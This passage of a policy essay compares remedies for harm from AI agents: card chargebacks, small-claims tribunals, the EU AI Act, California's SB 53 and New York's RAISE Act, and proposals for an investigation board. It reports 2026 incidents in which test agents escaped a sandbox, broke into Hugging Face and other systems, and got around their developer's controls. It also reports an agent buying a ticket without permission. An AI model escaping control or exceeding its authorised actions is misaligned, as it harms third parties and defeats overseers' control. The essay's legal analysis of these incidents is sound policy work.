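Purchases by agents don't fit the existing categories well. Under American law, a credit card charge is unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. In the Lisbon example, the customer had saved her card with the travel company and asked its agent about a flight. The company could argue that she had given it authority to buy, and she would reply that she had asked only for a search. Her bank would see a correct card number and a valid ticket, and might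 well side with the company.

Payment companies are developing better evidence for such disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digital "mandates" that the user signs. One type records what the user wants and any limits, such as a maximum price. Another records the user's approval of particular items at a particular total. If the airline had required a mandate and could not produce one, the bank would have a simple reason to reverse the £1,840 payment. The protocol doesn't specify who bears the loss, though, so the card networks would have to write that into their rules.

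A signed mandate is much shorter than an agent's full log, but it could have more effect because the bank that reads it can also return the money. It would also protect merchants, since some customers dispute purchases they made and later regretted, and they could falsely blame their agents.

Chargebacks can't help someone who paid by bank transfer, as in the timber supplier's case. Since October 2024, British banks have usually had to reimburse up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks someone into sending a transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so the victim doesn't have to find the fraudster. The rule covers fraud but not an honest mistake by an agent. A similar rule for agents' mistakes would give banks a reason to check large transfers before sending them.

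### Low-cost tribunals

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the Air Canada chatbot case, handles most small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars online. Applying costs 75 dollars for a claim of 3,000 dollars or less, and asking for a decision costs another 50. The two sides, who generally represent themselves, first try to settle with help from tribunal staff. If they can't, a tribunal member decides the case, usually on written evidence. The winner can then file the order in court and enforce it like a court judgment.

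The tribunal is cheap enough for a dispute over one plane ticket, and it can order a party to hand over documents. But the claimant has to name someone to sue and then collect the money, which is easy with a national airline and almost impossible with an anonymous operator.

The European Small Claims Procedure extends the idea to cross-border claims of up to €5,000. The claimant fills in a standard form, the defendant has 30 days to answer, and the court normally decides from documents. Every EU country except Denmark must enforce the judgment without a separate recognition procedure. A traveler in Vienna could use it against a company in Dublin whose AI agent bought an unwanted ticket, but not against an operator in Brazil.

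### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons.

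Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure.

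According to another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider can send an incomplete report first but must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule protects evidence that a log can't replace. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, outsiders couldn't test how the main model behaved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

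These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the logging rules, so it is less clear whether its date has moved. But because it applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before the other duties start.

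The Act gives fairly little to a person with a complaint. Anyone can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to investigate or award compensation. The authority can order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines, which go to public funds. Complainants have no right under the Act to see the log and would have to ask a court for it under another law.

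These rules don't cover most everyday agents. Neither a travel company's booking agent nor the furniture maker's payment agent would normally count as high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require either company to keep a log.

### The Commission and general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

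The Commission therefore has far more power than METR had. It can demand information and fine companies that refuse or give misleading answers. It may mainly lack staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first test is the series of incidents in which agents escaped from testing. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission's planned investigations could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission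 was still assessing the companies' replies.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The company sent no formal report about the Austrian wiki or an earlier incident at RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The RubyGems incident, in May, forced the site to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Outside security researchers revealed the company's role in September.

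OpenAI may not have had to report these incidents, because nobody died and the damage was limited. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover even the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

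A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed is more specific. It gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The developer still has some discretion in deciding whether a breach is "serious", and is usually the only one with the logs.

The larger dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't apply to the test. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He sees no consensus on what the AI Office can do about a model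 still in testing.

The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and that Hugging Face's servers were real. OpenAI could reply that this phrase means planned trials outside the laboratory, whereas its agents escaped from a closed test. The Commission could add that the exemption is much weaker for the remaining agents, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

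A broad exemption would leave a serious gap, since developers often test their most capable models before anyone else can use them. But if the Act covered every experiment, developers might have to treat ordinary research like a product launch. A sensible boundary would exempt an experiment until it affects someone outside the company. The current text doesn't clearly say this, so a court may have to decide.

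Even if the Commission wins that argument, its powers may not suit the problem. An order to withdraw a model from sale achieves nothing if the developer never sold it and has already shut it down. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests to Soares that regulators could instead require safeguards for future tests, possibly including limits on internet access. The timing could also help OpenAI, because the attack happened about three weeks before the Commission's powers took effect, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

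### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reports go to the government, not the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why the July incident didn't qualify.

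An incident counts under SB 53 if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the files that make it work, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

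OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but no one was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The last description doesn't require any harm, and the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. However, it excludes such behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this as excluding OpenAI's test, but that reading is open to challenge because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company. California would also have to show that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

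A duty to report would have added little in this case, since OpenAI announced its role the day after it made the connection. It might have mattered more in the RubyGems incident, which became public only because outsiders investigated. The 15-day deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that rarely reads its logs will find few incidents to report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Fischer and Presta write that New York and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define an incident essentially as California does, and that no escape so far has clearly met that definition. New York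 will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but probably not about more incidents.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for better rules on sharing information. A simple improvement would be to require a report whenever a developer's agent enters someone else's computer without permission, however small the damage. The rule could also require the developer to tell the victim, because Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach from reports to an office in Sacramento or Albany.

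### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Who may demand the record | Who can start a case | What the forum can order | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders and the NTSB | Investigators | The board, after an accident | Nothing; it makes recommendations | Anyone with evidence in the US; others through the Chicago Convention |
| Domain-name arbitration | The arbitration body, from the registrar | A trademark owner | Cancellation or transfer of the address | Anyone who registers a covered address |
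| Card chargebacks | The banks and the card network | The cardholder | Return of the payment | Merchants that accept cards |
| British Columbia's tribunal | The tribunal, from either side | Anyone with a small claim | Payment of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars | A named person or company with a link to the province |
| EU rules for high-risk AI, from December 2027 | National authorities | The authority; anyone can complain to it | Corrections, withdrawal, fines | Companies whose systems are sold or used in the EU |
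| EU rules for general-purpose models | The Commission | The Commission; businesses that build on a model can complain | Corrections, restriction, recall, fines | Developers that sell models in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | The Attorney General, with a subpoena | The Attorney General | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The largest developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The Attorney General, with a subpoena | The Attorney General | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The largest developers |

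In chargebacks, domain-name arbitration and the tribunal, the person harmed can start a case and get a direct remedy. None of the AI laws in the table provides compensation to the victim, and under all of them a public authority decides whether to act. The AI laws allow much larger penalties, which are better suited to a case against a big developer than to a dispute over one purchase.

The older systems also work with modest records. A card statement, a registration record or a screenshot is often enough, because each forum decides a narrow question. The NTSB needs much richer data, but it has specialists who can interpret them.

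### Proposals for compulsory investigation

The incidents of 2026 led to several US proposals for stronger government powers. Two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The government could use such a power to stop a dangerous system quickly, but that wouldn't by itself show what had gone wrong.

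In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organizations including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to the Senate. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits. They also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

OpenAI also supports some compulsory rules. It asked Congress to require incident reporting, independent assessment and evaluations before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has endorsed a measure that would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. National rules could help OpenAI by replacing many different state laws, but its support makes it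 harder to argue that the industry couldn't cope with outside scrutiny.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird proposes placing independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, while a bipartisan commission works out the government's longer-term role. She cites the commission on the September 11 attacks as a precedent. Unlike an investigator who arrives after the damage, a reviewer already working inside a company could have noticed the warnings in May and June.

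Most of these proposals concern checks on models before or during use. An investigation board would instead take over the evidence after a serious incident. To improve on the METR inquiry, where OpenAI set the terms, it would need legal power to preserve logs and models, choose which records to examine, and interview staff. It would also need its own computing power to read the transcripts and the right to publish its findings without the company's approval.

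Jackson and Ford point out that there is no agreement yet on what regular outside monitoring should look like or how to back it with enforcement. The history of aviation suggests one way to divide the work: a board finds the cause of an accident, and a separate regulator decides whether to impose changes or penalties.

### Objections and replies

An investigation board would be expensive. The NTSB has roughly 400 employees and spends around $145 million a year, and AI specialists can earn far more in industry. The caseload could also be large, since OpenAI alone disclosed more than 80 losses of control. But the board could investigate minor escapes briefly, as the NTSB does with most small-plane crashes, and save in-depth study for more serious incidents. A levy on large developers could pay for it, as fees on financial firms pay for Britain's financial ombudsman.

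Smaller developers and deployers are a harder case, because a rule that costs OpenAI almost nothing could burden a business with five employees. The timber supplier and the furniture maker would probably gain more from a transfer limit that is on by default and insurance that pays quickly than from a new agency.

Heavy penalties could also lead developers that have to report every escape to run fewer difficult tests or monitor them less closely. The best protection is to penalize failure to report an incident more than the incident itself, as Australia's planned regulator would. The law would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, or companies could avoid the reporting duty by not looking for incidents.

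A third worry is that the industry or the government could gain control of the forum. NTSB investigators depend on manufacturers' knowledge, and AI investigators would depend on developers even more. The NTSB can restrict a company that abuses its role. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information in the Alaska Airlines investigation after the company shared details with reporters. METR would have found it much harder to discipline OpenAI, because METR was there by invitation.

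Political control may be harder to prevent. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at the US government's center for AI safety, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Fixed terms and members from both parties help but don't guarantee independence. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Letting several bodies, such as a federal board and state attorneys general, see the same evidence would make it harder for any one official to cover up an incident.

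The conflict between candor and punishment is the hardest to resolve. Employees will tell investigators less if their words can later convict them or cost their employer millions. Aviation deals with this partly through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally doesn't penalize pilots for accidental violations they report to NASA within 10 days, but the protection excludes crimes and accidents.

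Agent logs need less of this protection than interviews do. A pilot who knows that lawyers will hear the cockpit recording may speak less freely, but an agent's developer can keep recording. A law could therefore give victims and prosecutors access to the logs, with safeguards for privacy and trade secrets, while keeping employees' statements to the board out of lawsuits. The developer would still be liable for the harm. Employees would have less reason to fear requests like Alabama's for the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern.

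Some of these problems would disappear if governments relied on existing courts and attorneys general, which can already compel evidence and, unlike the NTSB, impose penalties. British Columbia's tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake without any AI law, and California sued OpenAI within four months of the attack under old laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. New agencies can take years to set up, and the technology may have changed completely by then.

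This argument is fairly strong for ordinary purchases and payments. Banks and small-claims tribunals know how to handle a disputed £1,840 ticket, and they mainly need clearer rules on when an agent has permission to spend. The argument is weaker for incidents inside large developers. California says its subpoenas produced almost none of the raw evidence that METR saw in August. A court will ask whether OpenAI broke particular laws, and a settlement could end the case without a public explanation of the cause. Other developers running similar tests need that explanation soon, even if OpenAI broke no law.
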